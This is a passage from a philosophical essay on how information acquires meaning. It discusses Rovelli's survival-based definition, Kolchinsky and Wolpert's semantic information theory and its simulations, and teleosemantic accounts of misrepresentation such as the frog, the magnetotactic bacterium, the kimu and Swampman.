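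Rovelli also uses the definition to explain truth, so that state L is "not true" when the food is on the right. He calls this notion deflationary because it rests on how effective it is to act as if something were so, and compares it with judging a scientific theory by the success of its predictions. The meaning of state L could be fixed either by where the food usually is when the switch is in L, or by where the food is when swimming left succeeds. For the normal bacterium, both give "food on the left". The mutant's switch is usually in L when the food is on the right, so the first gives "food on the right" and the second still gives "food on the left". If success fixes the meaning, as Rovelli's remarks suggest, the mutant is wrong nine times out of ten. But then the meaning of the state comes from what it makes the bacterium do, and the correlation only determines how often the state is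 true.

Rovelli's account of signals has two conditions. The first is that something else could easily take the signal's place. One could describe a phone's ring as ordinary physical causation, in which the air vibrates and nerves fire, but according to Rovelli it is a signal partly because a beep or a vibration would do as well. Similarly, life could presumably have worked with two letters of the genetic code swapped. The second condition is that the carrier correlates with something, such as a caller or an infection, so that breaking the correlation could damage the organism. The first condition separates signals from supplies. With different internal wiring, a cell could use another molecule to signal the presence of sugar, but it could not burn that molecule instead. The phone meets the second condition only in the indirect sense, since missing most calls does nobody any harm.

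### Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory

Useful information is easy to define if one assigns a goal from outside. For example, tomorrow's share prices are useful to a trader who wants to make money. But Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that information defined this way has meaning for the scientist who attributes the goal, not for the system itself. They also set aside teleosemantics, on which a state means what it was selected to indicate, because they want a definition that applies to things with no evolutionary past. They look instead to research on *autonomous agents*, systems that actively maintain their own existence. Some of this research kept a place for interpretation. *Meaning for observers and agents* (Nehaniv, 1999) took up Charles Peirce's view that the connection between a sign and what it signifies "must be mediated by an interpretant", roughly the understanding or effect that the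 sign produces. Kolchinsky and Wolpert need no interpretant, because their theory depends on whether the system continues to exist.

They divide the world into a system and its environment, choose a starting probability distribution over the joint states of the two, and let both evolve for a time τ. They then measure the system's *viability*, its degree of existence, as the negative of its Shannon entropy:

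V = p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …

Here the probabilities are those of the states the system might be in at time τ. V is higher when the system reliably stays within a few states than when it could be in any of a vast number.

Low entropy is linked to staying alive because a system's atoms can be arranged in far more dead ways than living ones. The possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living arrangements by an estimated factor of 2 to the power of 46 million. Kolchinsky and Wolpert show that high entropy therefore limits the chance of being alive. If a toy system has 2¹⁰⁰ states, of which 2²⁰ are viable, and an entropy of 60 bits, its chance of being in a viable state is at most about one half. Low entropy does not guarantee being alive, since a system can stay reliably in a few states that are all dead. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also point out that a human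 and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so low entropy does not imply that a system has remained the same kind of thing.

To find out how much the system gains from its correlations, they scramble them all, as Rovelli does. The *value of information* is the system's viability in the real case minus its viability in the scrambled one. But this does not show which part of the correlation makes the difference. Suppose a system has 1,001 bits of information about its environment. One bit specifies which of two places contains food, and the other 1,000 have no effect on its survival. Scrambling everything would destroy all 1,001 bits together.

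So they also consider partial scrambling, by *coarse-graining*, which sorts the possible states of the environment into groups and makes the system's state depend only on the group. The groupings range from one state per group, which changes nothing, to a single group for all states, which scrambles everything. The *optimal intervention* is the grouping that preserves the fewest bits while leaving viability unchanged, and those bits are the system's *semantic information*. In the example, the optimal intervention keeps the bit about the food and discards the other 1,000, so the *semantic efficiency*, the share of the information that is semantic, is 1/1,001.

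The optimal intervention also determines what a state means. The *semantic content* of a state is the set of probabilities it gives for the environment after the intervention has removed all the meaningless distinctions. Unlike mutual information, semantic information is asymmetric, because it is defined by the viability of the system, not of the environment. A bacterium swimming in a nutrient solution has semantic information about the solution, but we would not expect the solution to have any about the bacterium.

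A state's content is not always unique. An animal may know of two food sources and have time to reach only one. Erasing its information about one makes no difference to its survival as long as it keeps its information about the other. There are therefore two optimal interventions, and its state is about the first source under one and the second source under the other. Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat this as redundancy, which is reasonable for measuring the amount of meaningful information but less satisfactory as an account of meaning, because an animal that knows about both sources has a state that is about both.

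They distinguish two kinds of semantic information. *Stored* semantic information comes from correlations that exist at the start, such as a bird's memory of where it hid its food. *Observed* semantic information is acquired over time, as when a bacterium keeps sampling the water. They measure the flow of new information by *transfer entropy*, which is how much the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state, given the system's present state. To find the observed kind, they scramble this flow and leave the starting correlations alone.

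### A model, a rock, a hurricane and a bird

Their own demonstration uses an agent on a line of five locations. The agent starts at location 3, in the middle, and a unit of food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has exact information about the food's location, which amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. It moves towards the food, eats it once within one step, and dies if it goes too long without eating.

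If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't need to know which of these it is. The optimal intervention puts those three locations in one group and leaves 1 and 5 separate. The groups have probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, which gives 1.37 bits of semantic information, an efficiency of about 0.6. The value of the information after five steps is about 22.1 bits. This is much larger than 1.37 because it measures the entropy the agent avoids by not starving, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert gave a dead agent 100 bits of internal entropy and a live one none. They divide the value by the 2.32 bits of mutual information to get a return of about 9.5 per bit. Real returns could be far higher. They imagine a system that learns which of two places contains a hamburger with a million joules of energy. At room temperature, acquiring that one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules,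 and having it saves half a million joules on average.

In a second version, the agent moves away from the food. It still has 2.32 bits of information about the food and 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value of this information is −13.7 bits. Kolchinsky and Wolpert take negative value to show how a system can misrepresent the world, but in this example the agent has perfect information about the food and uses it badly. If a state that correctly registers food at location 1 and sends the agent to location 5 is anything like a belief, it seems to be a true belief with a bad policy attached.

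They also describe three cases in words. Swapping rocks between fields makes hardly any difference to how many crumble to dust within a year, so a rock's information has very little value. A hurricane is a better test because, like an organism, it is sustained by a flow of energy, in its case from warm sea to cold air. But hurricanes moved to other places with warm seas and cold air would be in much the same condition an hour later, so their information has little value too. A bird that hides food for the winter has more valuable information, because if it were moved to a random forest it could not find its stores and would be more likely to die within the year.

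These verdicts depend on what one swaps with what. Suppose half the lumps in a collection of fist-sized lumps are ice lying in Antarctica and the other half are granite lying in the Sahara. A lump's material shares one bit of information with the climate around it. Scrambling that bit would put half of the ice in the Sahara, where it would melt, so the bit affects how well the lumps last. By Kolchinsky and Wolpert's definition, it is one bit of stored semantic information, though few people would say that a lump of ice knows it is in Antarctica.

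The observed kind does better here. Anyone who knows that a lump is ice also knows its climate, so the climate provides no new information about what the lump will do next. The transfer entropy is therefore zero, and the lump has no observed semantic information. Anyone who wants the theory to pick out something like sensing should probably rely on the observed kind. But the bird's memory of its stores is the stored kind, and it is as good a candidate for meaning as anything in the bacterium.

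### Later models

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, applied the theory to a simulated forager. It moves across a plane at constant speed, burning fuel, and turns towards any food within its sensing range, but it can collect food only within a shorter range. They measured its viability by its expected lifetime, and scrambled its information by adding random error to the direction of its turns. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 levels of error.

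Small errors hardly affected expected lifetime, but it fell steeply beyond a point that Sowinski and colleagues call the *semantic threshold*. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the forager's collecting range to its sensing range, not on its speed or how fast it burns fuel. If the forager can collect food from half as far away as it can sense it, an error of up to 30 degrees in either direction still brings it close enough, and this accuracy requires log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, per sighting. The threshold was the same for foragers that wandered in several different ways. Sowinski and colleagues also found a counterpart to Rovelli's case of plenty. When food is dense enough for its speed, a forager with a completely random sensor is practically immortal, so information about where the food is would add almost nothing to its survival.

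The plateau before the threshold is not quite flat, because a forager that sets off at a slight angle travels slightly further to its food. This is a problem for the strict definition, which says that semantic information is whatever must be kept to avoid losing *any* viability. A perfect sense of direction takes infinitely many bits, and each one shortens the journey slightly, so the definition, taken literally, makes them all meaningful. *Semantic Information in MC* (Brand, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by allowing a 10% loss of viability. Allowing a small loss is sensible, but its size is another number that somebody has to choose.

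Brand and colleagues' study comes closest to Rovelli's example. A simulated bacterium on a ten-by-ten grid counts the nutrients in its own and the surrounding squares, from 0 to 9. It keeps moving in the same direction unless the count falls or is zero, in which case it moves at random. Without food it lasts twenty steps. They scrambled its information by capping the number of nutrients it could sense. Where food was scarcest, a bacterium that could count only to 3 survived nearly as well as one that could count to 9. Where food was more plentiful, it had to count to 4 to do so, probably because a lower limit is reached too often to reveal differences in concentration. In the poorest environment, survival rose roughly in line with the information acquired, but in richer ones it levelled off. M would vary in the same way, with information gradually losing value as food became more abundant.

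Other work extends the theory to planets and molecules. *Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) treats the vegetation of an imaginary planet as the agent, and the star and the temperature as its environment. Black and white daisies warm or cool the planet by absorbing or reflecting light. Trying every possible scrambling would have taken too much computation, so the study measured only the correlations. Its results therefore describe how closely the daisies and the climate are linked, but not which of the links keep the daisies alive. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, 2025) proposes testing the theory on self-copying molecules, which almost nobody would call alive, in a reactor where the light alternates between weak and strong. If the mixture keeps a trace of recent conditions, and those conditions help to predict the next ones,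 it should produce more copies.

A result from October 2026 supports adding survival to information. In *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) prove that, in a simple task with a sensor and an actuator, successful control requires a minimum amount of information when the challenges are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other route to the output. They then construct controllers with identical information profiles, one of which succeeds while the other fails. These controllers parallel the bacterium and its mutant, in a setting where everything can be proved.

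### What the scientist chooses

If meaning depends on viability, it matters who defines viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert write that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system", which sounds very like the approach they rejected in the case of the trader. They defend it by arguing that viability applies to anything, from a rock to a galaxy, while a goal such as making money is specific to one situation, and that a system must usually exist to achieve any goal. They add that it may be possible to derive viability objectively, for instance from the states into which the system and its environment tend to settle.

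In later work, by contrast, Sowinski and colleagues call the forager's viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues write that viability emerges from the agent's own dynamics rather than being imposed from outside. Kolchinsky is an author of both papers. The claim is fairly harmless for the forager, because Sowinski and colleagues got the same threshold whether they used the median lifetime or the average. But for a planet of daisies, viability is the share of the habitable land that the daisies cover, which is a natural measure but still one that researchers chose.

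Some applications drop the restriction to survival. *On Drug Delivery System Parameter Optimisation via Semantic Information Theory* (2025) defines semantic information as what a system needs to "achieve its goal or maintain its existence". In *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025), viability may be a matter of energy spent or of a resource such as carbon or phosphorus, depending on the scenario. These are reasonable tools for engineers and modellers. But the goal of a drug-delivery system belongs to the doctor and the patient, so the information it uses gets its meaning from them, as a sentence gets its meaning from the people who use it.

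Bartlett (2024), in *Causal Leverage Density*, removes viability from the definition. He scrambles some of the information in a system, measures how far the system's possible futures change as a result, and divides by the number of bits scrambled. His example is the Buddha's teachings, which changed the world but may have done nothing for the Buddha's own survival. This is a good counterexample to a narrow reading of survival. But his measure also makes a crack in a boulder meaningful if it determines which way the boulder rolls, and this comes close to the pansemanticism that Rovelli avoids with his survival condition.

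Besides viability, the results depend on three choices: where the system ends and the environment begins, how long to wait, and what the starting probabilities are. Moving the boundary can change whether a correlation's significance is positive or negative. A worker bee that detects a mammal at the hive stings it and dies. The correlation between her alarm and the intruder shortens her life, so its significance is negative for her but positive for the colony. The four variables in the daisy example can be divided between agent and environment in 14 ways. LuValle and colleagues treat the boundary as something the observer specifies, and suggest moving it to test whether the results hold.

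Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose to set the boundary, the timescale and the starting distribution objectively, by choosing whichever ones maximise semantic information or its value. For example, one could fix the boundary and the timescale, then find the starting distribution under which information is most valuable to the system. They describe this as the environment for which the system is "best fit". One could also search through boundaries and timescales to find agents automatically, as the places where semantic information is high. They leave the details to future work, including which measure to maximise.

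For the bacterium in the table, an easy search by hand shows that M is greatest, at 0.25, when the food is equally often on each side and the switch always matches it. The bacterium in the pond has a switch that fails one time in ten. This difference may be an advantage, because it lets the state be wrong. If state L means what it is best fit to indicate, then it means "food on the left" even when the food is on the right, and in those cases it is in error. The method would also correct the verdict on the agent that flees its food. A state that sends the agent to location 5 is best fit to indicate food at 5, so an agent in that state when the food is at 1 does misrepresent where the food is.

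The method works less well for lumps of matter. When they swapped rocks between fields, Kolchinsky and Wolpert found that a rock's information has almost no value. But the distribution that makes a lump's information as valuable as possible would be something like ice in Antarctica and granite in the Sahara. So the procedure meant to remove the scientist's choices would also remove Kolchinsky and Wolpert's reason for saying that rocks have almost no meaningful information. They could reply by maximising only the observed kind of information, or by ruling out distributions that never occur. The second reply requires an account of which distributions are real.

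Rovelli's definition needs such an account too, because P and P̃ depend on how often each combination occurs. According to *Tractatus Quanticus* (Covoni and Rovelli 2025), a set of numbered propositions in the style of Wittgenstein, facts and their probabilities hold only relative to a perspective, but any physical system can embody a perspective, with or without a mind. The probabilities are "well-defined also in the absence of credences or agents". If that is right, the definition has the physical probabilities it needs. The propositions come with little argument, though, and one of them is "There is nothing wrong with circularity". Rovelli was more cautious in 2016, when he flagged the question of where the space of possibilities comes from.

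### A machine that protects itself

Suppose a pump contains a thermostat that turns on a cooling fan when it detects heat. Half the days are hot, and the thermostat is right 90% of the time on hot and cool days alike. If the fan is off on a hot day, the pump has a 0.8 chance of burning out, and otherwise it is safe. Hot days with the fan off make up 5% of all days, so P, the daily chance of burning out, is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. With the correlation erased, they would make up 25%, so P̃ is 0.20 and M is 0.16, nearly as high as the bacterium's.

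Rovelli's definition excludes the pump only because he applies it to living systems, and his formula works just as well for burning out as for dying. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cannot exclude the pump for not being alive, since their theory covers any physical system and they mention robots as possible autonomous agents. The thermostat also responds to new information each day, so the pump passes the test that the lumps of ice failed. They suggest that a system is an agent to the extent that it has semantic information, which would make the pump an agent to a small extent.

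A bacterium that stops working soon falls apart, because it has to keep taking in energy and rebuilding itself. A pump that stops working can sit on a shelf for decades, and would probably last longer there than it would in use. The thermostat only protects it from one hazard. The definition could require that a system maintain itself through its own activity, and much of the literature on autonomous agents does require this. But M and the value of information only compare outcomes with and without the correlation, and the pump does well on that comparison. A robot that had to find its own power supply to keep running would be closer to the bacterium than the pump is.

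Household thermostats raise another difficulty. Getting the temperature right does nothing directly to protect a thermostat, but people throw out thermostats that don't work. Over ten years, an accurate one is more likely to stay on the wall than an inaccurate one. Its correlation with the temperature therefore helps to preserve it, and the definition counts that correlation as meaningful, even though the thermostat benefits only because of what its owner wants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss a similar arrangement from the user's side, in which an artificial pancreas measures a diabetic's blood glucose and delivers insulin. If the person is the system, the device belongs to the environment, and the information that the environment has about the system keeps the person alive.

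Rovelli could accept with little difficulty that the pump has a trace of meaning. He denies that meaning in his sense requires a mind, so the pump would not have to feel or think anything. But he would lose the idea that survival picks out a special class of correlations found in living things, and he would be close to saying that any well-designed safety device has meaning of its own. If that seems wrong, it is probably because of a difference in origin that does not affect M: an engineer put the thermostat in the pump for the owner's benefit, while the bacterium has its switch because its ancestors survived by using it.

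## Error, biological function and selection history

Philosophers who study meaning care about origins because correlation alone cannot account for mistakes. Their stock example is a frog. When something small and dark moves across its field of view, a signal in its visual system makes its tongue shoot out. In a pond the object is usually a fly, but in a laboratory it may be a pellet, and the frog snaps at that too. It seems natural to say that the frog mistook the pellet for a fly.

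### The disjunction problem

If the signal means whatever causes it, and both flies and pellets cause it, then it means "fly or pellet", and a pellet makes it true. Any other cause would become part of its meaning in the same way. Likewise, if a person mistakes a small fox for a cat, their thought "cat" would mean "cat or small fox". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) explains that a theory of this kind turns every would-be error into a non-error. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, after the "or". Dretske's 1981 definition faces a strict form of the problem because it requires certainty. If pellets sometimes set off the signal, the signal never makes a fly certain, so it carries the information "fly or pellet", not "fly".

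The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causal theories describes several difficulties with the proposal that only causes operating in normal conditions fix a signal's meaning. On this proposal, twelve rings mean twelve years because a tree adds a ring a year in ordinary weather, even though a terrible summer may leave no ring. But light from the fly also strikes the frog's retina in normal conditions, so the frog's signal might mean the pattern of light and not the fly. It might also mean "fly in good light". Even if it means "fly" in good light, nothing explains why it should keep that meaning at dusk.

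Jerry Fodor, who gave the disjunction problem its best-known form in 1984, thought correlation theories of meaning had a deeper problem than error. People can think of dogs when no dog is present without making a mistake, for instance when someone asks what kind of animal Fido is. Fodor called this the *robustness* of meaning, which Lancaster University's *Fodor* explains as the way a symbol can mean "cow" although things other than cows also cause it. He pointed out that a theory could solve the problem of error by setting aside all the sources of error and still leave robustness unexplained. Correlation, he argued, is not robust in this way, since smoke from a stage machine carries no information about a fire. Correlation is also everywhere, and meaning is not. Anyone who equates the two therefore ends up with pansemanticism, the view that meaning is everywhere, and Fodor took that as a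 sign that the equation was wrong.

His own proposal was *asymmetric dependence*. A symbol X in someone's head means "dog" if:

1. it is a law that dogs cause X;
2. anything else that causes X does so only because dogs do, while dogs would cause X even if the other things did not;
3. this dependence holds now, and is not just a matter of which link came first.

If dogs stopped causing X, foxes would stop too, because foxes cause X only when someone takes them for dogs. But if foxes stopped causing X because the person had learned to tell the two apart, dogs would still cause it. So X means "dog", and it is an error when a fox causes it. Smoke does not mean fire by this test, because the stage machine would still make smoke if fires did not. The third condition excludes cases like Pavlov's, in which a bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first. That dependence lies in the past,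 so it does not make salivation a thought about food.

But why should foxes cause X only because dogs do? X is presumably some pattern of firing neurons, and an electrode could produce it whether or not dogs did. Answering that X means "dog" and that people mistake foxes for dogs assumes the meaning that Fodor set out to explain. Several philosophers made this objection in the 1990s, and it is still the main one.

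The frog raises another difficulty. If flies turned pale, they would stop triggering the frog's signal, but dark pellets would still trigger it, so the pellets' effect does not depend on the flies'. If anything, flies trigger the signal only because small dark moving things do. By Fodor's test, the signal then means "small dark moving thing", and the frog makes no mistake when a pellet triggers it.

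### What a part is for

The height of the mercury in a glass tube depends on both temperature and air pressure, so the same tube could be a thermometer or a pressure gauge, depending on its function. If a change in pressure makes a thermometer read too high, the reading is wrong, even though the mercury's height follows from physical laws.

People give the tube its function. An explanation of meaning that doesn't presuppose minds needs functions that nobody assigned, and biology seems to have them, since hearts are for pumping blood. In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander proposed that a part's function is whatever earlier parts of its type did that helped the organism's ancestors reproduce and so caused natural selection to favour the part. On this account a part can fail to perform its function, as when a pineal gland is too damaged to secrete melatonin. Functions can also lapse. Selection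 for flight shaped an emu's wings, but flight is no longer their function, so many writers count only fairly recent selection.

On this definition, saying what a part is "supposed to do" only reports what happened and why. The phrase can sound like a moral judgement, but it implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

According to teleosemantics, a state's meaning depends on functions of this kind, which the bacterium's switch has and the pump's thermostat lacks. Defenders of the view disagree about which function determines the meaning, and they test their answers on the frog and on a bacterium that orients itself with internal magnets.

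### Dretske and the bacterium's compass

The bacterium is one of the magnetic kind that posed a problem for Scarantino's probabilities. Its magnets normally lead it down to oxygen-free mud, but a bar magnet held nearby can lead it upward, where it dies.

Information as Dretske had defined it cannot be false, so in 1986 he suggested that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can misrepresent. The bacterium misled by a bar magnet seemed to be an example of what he was looking for, "nature's way of making a mistake".

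He then saw a problem. The magnets may have the function of indicating oxygen-free water, in which case the bar magnet causes an error. But they indicate oxygen-free water only *by* indicating the direction of the magnetic field, and selection favoured them for doing both. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local field, they are working correctly even when the bar magnet leads the bacterium to its death. A second sense organ would not settle the matter, because if the bacterium also used light to find the mud, its state could still have the function of indicating "this magnetic direction or dim light".

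Dretske's solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep acquiring new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of nearby cues that its state could be about, so the state must be about the distant thing that all the cues indicate. On this view, a bacterium that cannot learn has no state with a definite meaning, and neither does a frog whose prey detector is innate. This seems too strict, because many animals' senses work without such learning. Dretske apparently gave up the general requirement in 1988, though he still thought a state needed a history of learning for its meaning to explain behaviour.

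Fodor had already attacked theories that rely on learning. A pupil might learn to produce X when shown dogs, then produce X on meeting a fox after the training ends. It would have done the same if the fox had appeared during training, so we could equally say that it learned "dog or fox". One could reply that the teacher meant "dog", but that brings in a mind. The objection works best against human teaching. An animal that learns from results needs no teacher's intentions, because a meal rewards some of its responses but not others.

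### Millikan and the user of the signal

For Ruth Millikan, every representation has a producer and a consumer, which selection or learning has shaped to work together. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, the beaver is the producer and its neighbours, who dive for cover, are the consumers. In the frog, the visual system produces the signal and the mechanism that launches the tongue consumes it. On some past occasions, the consumer's response helped its kind to survive and spread. The signal means whatever it had to match on those occasions for the response to help in its usual way.

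Diving in response to a splash helped beavers when there was danger at that place and time, so the splash means that there is danger there and then. It can mean this even if it rarely coincides with danger. Suppose a dive reduces a beaver's fitness by 1 unit, while staying on the surface when a predator is near reduces it by 100. If only one splash in ten coincides with a predator, a beaver that always dives loses 1 unit per splash, and one that never dives loses 10 on average. Selection will favour the divers, and the splash means "danger" even though it is false nine times out of ten. David Papineau treats the alarm calls of vervet monkeys in the same way in *Teleosemantics* (2016). The monkeys look up when they hear the eagle call, so the call is true when looking up is the right thing to do. If there is no eagle, the call is false, whereas Scarantino had to say that it truly indicated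 a higher probability of one.

The frog's tongue helped its ancestors by catching food, not by responding to light on the retina. The signal that triggers the tongue therefore means "frog food here", which is false of a lead pellet but would be true of a pellet of meat. Similarly, the bacterium's magnets helped its ancestors by leading them to water without oxygen, so the magnets' direction means "oxygen-free water this way", which is false near the bar magnet.

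Critics have argued that this method assigns too much content to a signal. Frogs also needed gravity and oxygen to benefit from eating flies. A common reply is that these conditions held whether or not the frog was signalling, so they are not specific to the signal. But an infected fly doesn't nourish a frog either, and a hungry crow beside the fly may kill the frog. The method therefore seems to imply that the signal means "healthy food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of producing such a signal only if something reaching the frog's eye carried information about infections and crows, and nothing does. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the signal's meaning depend partly on the producer, while Millikan's early writings seem to make it depend only on the consumer.

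Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is harder to dismiss. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them an enjoyable brain state that red things cause. Each morning these kimu climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's account, the brain state means "no snorf this way". Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it would run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Pietroski thinks it obvious that the kimu see red and have no thoughts about snorf.

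### Neander and what the senses respond to

Neander's theory implies, as Pietroski holds, that the kimu's state means "red". She holds that a sensory state means whatever the sensory system has the function of responding to by producing that state. To respond to something is to be caused by it to do something, and natural selection can't favour a sensitivity that no ancestor had. A frog's eye responds to a thing's being small, dark and moving, not to its nutritional value or its being a fly, so the signal means "small, dark and moving".

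This account has to explain why the state means the distant cause rather than the light on the retina, a problem that also arose for Dretske. Neander's rule is that if selection favoured responding to both the nearby cause and the distant one, and favoured the first response *as a means* to the second, then the state means the distant cause. Frogs evolved to respond to patterns of light in order to respond to small dark things, not the other way round, so under this rule the frog's state means the small dark thing.

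On her account, a frog that snaps at a pellet makes no mistake. Some of her critics think this leaves too little room for error, but the account does count some signals as false. A frog with a damaged thalamus will try to catch an experimenter's hand or its own legs, and its signal is false because these are not small dark moving things.

Research on vision supports Neander's view. Researchers who study how toads and frogs catch prey explain this behavior by the visible features that trigger it, and in mainstream theories the visual system registers an object's surface features before it registers what the object is good for. On Millikan's theory, by contrast, a simple animal may represent only the benefit, such as food.

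Neander wrote about sensory systems, and it is a stretch to call a string of magnets one, but her principle is easy to apply. Oxygen has no influence on which way the magnets point, so they cannot mean anything about oxygen. They mean that the field points this way, and the bar magnet causes no error. One might instead read them as being about the *earth's* field, with the field around the bacterium as the nearby cause. The bar magnet would then cause an error, but the error would be about magnetism, not oxygen. The difference from Millikan is clearest in a case without a bar magnet. If a northern bacterium is moved to southern waters, its magnets take it up towards the oxygen, and Millikan would count its state as false while Neander would count it as true.

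### Shea and the explanation of success

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, starts from the idea that correct representation explains why a system's behaviour succeeds and misrepresentation explains why it fails. He looks for three things that tend to occur together in nature. The system produces some outcome *robustly*, in response to a range of inputs and in varied conditions. The outcome has been *stabilised*, meaning that natural selection, learning or the organism's own survival explains why the system still tends to produce it. And the system produces the outcome by exploiting relations, such as correlation, between its internal states and the world. A state then means the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome.

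For the frog, the outcome is catching a fly at a certain place. Different cells in the retina send the tongue to different places, so each cell's signal is about a fly at a particular place, not flies in general. The signal also correlates with a pattern of light, perhaps more closely than with flies. But the pattern helps to explain the catch only because it correlates with the fly, so the fly's location explains the catch more directly. The signal doesn't mean "small dark thing", because being small and dark isn't what makes a fly help keep the frog alive. It doesn't mean "thing worth eating" either, because the frog has other signals that help it catch other prey, and giving them all the same meaning would hide what each one does. Shea thinks nothing decides between "fly" and "flying nutritious object", and he settles for "something flyish" at that location.

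Shea rejects Neander's view that what the frog can tell apart limits what it can represent. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark moving things that are not flies, it will go hungry. We can explain this by saying that the toad misrepresented them as flies, but not by saying that it correctly detected small dark moving things. He makes a similar point with an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in pools that are nearly always inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look and smell of the plants, but it needs water, and a pool elsewhere would serve just as well, so the frog's state is about water. By the same reasoning, if the kimu are as simple as the frog, their state is about snorf. Shea gives little weight to the intuition that it is about red.

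Shea and Neander disagree much less than they seem to, because Neander is explaining how the toad picks things out and Shea is explaining why its behaviour succeeds or fails. Shea accepts that complicated visual systems, like the human one, represent size, shape and colour on the way to recognising a fly.

The magnetic bacterium may not meet Shea's first condition, robustness. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes does not do so robustly, but one that also responds to light does, though barely. A bacterium that steered by its magnets alone would seem to resemble the first plant and so represent nothing. If another sense also guided it, it would probably qualify, and its magnets would then represent oxygen-free water.

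| Account | Frog's signal | Is a lead pellet an error? | Bacterium's magnets | Is the bar magnet an error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation alone | fly or pellet | no | oxygen-free water or bar magnet | no |
| Fodor | small dark moving thing | no | the field points this way | no |
| Dretske (1986) | nothing definite without learning | unsettled | nothing definite | unsettled |
| Millikan | frog food | yes | oxygen-free water this way | yes |
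| Neander | small dark moving thing | no | the field points this way | no, or only about magnetism |
| Shea | something flyish | yes | oxygen-free water this way, if anything | yes, if it means anything |

The entries for Shea, and for Fodor and Neander on the bacterium, apply each philosopher's principles to a case the principles were not designed for.

### Is a function a fact or a description?

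So much disagreement about the frog may suggest that the meaning is in the theorist's description and not in the frog. Fodor argued for something close to this. Suppose that in the frog's pond the flies and the small dark moving things are exactly the same things. Snapping at flies is then just as good for the frog as snapping at small dark moving things, so we can describe the detector's function either way. If its content depends on which description we choose, we have not explained content in physical terms.

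Shea replies that selection is a causal process, so a true description of the flies need not identify what caused the frogs to survive. Even if every fly is small and dark, frogs survived because the flies were nutritious. Millikan and Neander gave a similar reply about rabbits that freeze when they see a dog. Freezing at things that look like dogs would have raised the rabbits' fitness only because some of those things were dogs. A critic could object that the dogs mattered because they were predators, so perhaps the rabbit's state means "predator".

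The difficulty also arises when no properties coincide, because selection favours whole chains of effects. Neander's example is an antelope population in which an altered form of haemoglobin spread. It increased oxygen uptake, which let the antelopes climb higher and reach richer summer pasture, and this improved their health and helped them survive and breed. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all of these effects. Similarly, the frog's detector responded to small dark things and helped the frog catch them, which fed it and kept it alive. Neander picks the start of this chain and Millikan picks a later link.

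Whether the haemoglobin spread, and what made it spread, are questions about the past whose answers don't depend on who asks. Choosing one link as *the* function looks more like a decision about what to explain. In *Reading Mother Nature's Mind* (2021), Millikan defends a stronger position against the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who finds indeterminate content unproblematic. She grants that it is often vague what selection favoured a trait for, but holds that the vagueness is local and that most of nature's purposes are determinate within quite narrow limits. Shea thinks a simple system should have somewhat indeterminate content, because it lacks the parts that would make finer distinctions matter. Marc Artiga is less willing to accept indeterminacy in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* (2020). He notes that biologists may disagree over whether certain neurons represent prey, a flying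 insect or a black dot, but are reluctant to say that the neurons represent all of these at once.

The frog's content could be vague and still objective, just as a mountain exists independently of geographers even though it has no exact edge. But this comparison addresses only the vagueness. Shea often chooses between candidate contents by asking which gives the better explanation, and how good an explanation is may depend on what someone wants to know. Frances Egan has argued that his account contains a pragmatic element that he does not recognise, and Shea responded in a later reply to his reviewers. Searle would go further than Egan, since he counts functions themselves as observer-relative.

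### Swampman and the protocell

If meaning depends on history, two physically identical things can differ in what their states mean. Donald Davidson gave the best-known example in 1987. Particles in a swamp come together by chance to form an exact physical copy of Davidson. The copy, called Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy without anyone noticing the difference. But he has no ancestors or history of selection, and he has learned nothing. Standard versions of teleosemantics therefore imply that his heart has no function and his brain states are not about anything.

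Many people find this absurd. Millikan and Neander reply that the intuition is mistaken. In 1700 it was natural to think that something could be water without being H₂O, and that was wrong, because the underlying nature of water settles what counts as water. If the underlying nature of belief is historical, Swampman only seems to have beliefs. Papineau says instead that Swampman may well have beliefs, but that teleosemantics is a claim about what beliefs are in the actual world, where Swampman doesn't exist. Critics object that this gives up on saying what belief is.

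Consciousness makes the Swampman case harder for teleosemantics. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman has Davidson's experiences. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, so his experience is about something. A defender of teleosemantics must either deny that experience depends only on the present brain, as Dretske did, or hold that someone can have experiences without any genuine thoughts about the world.

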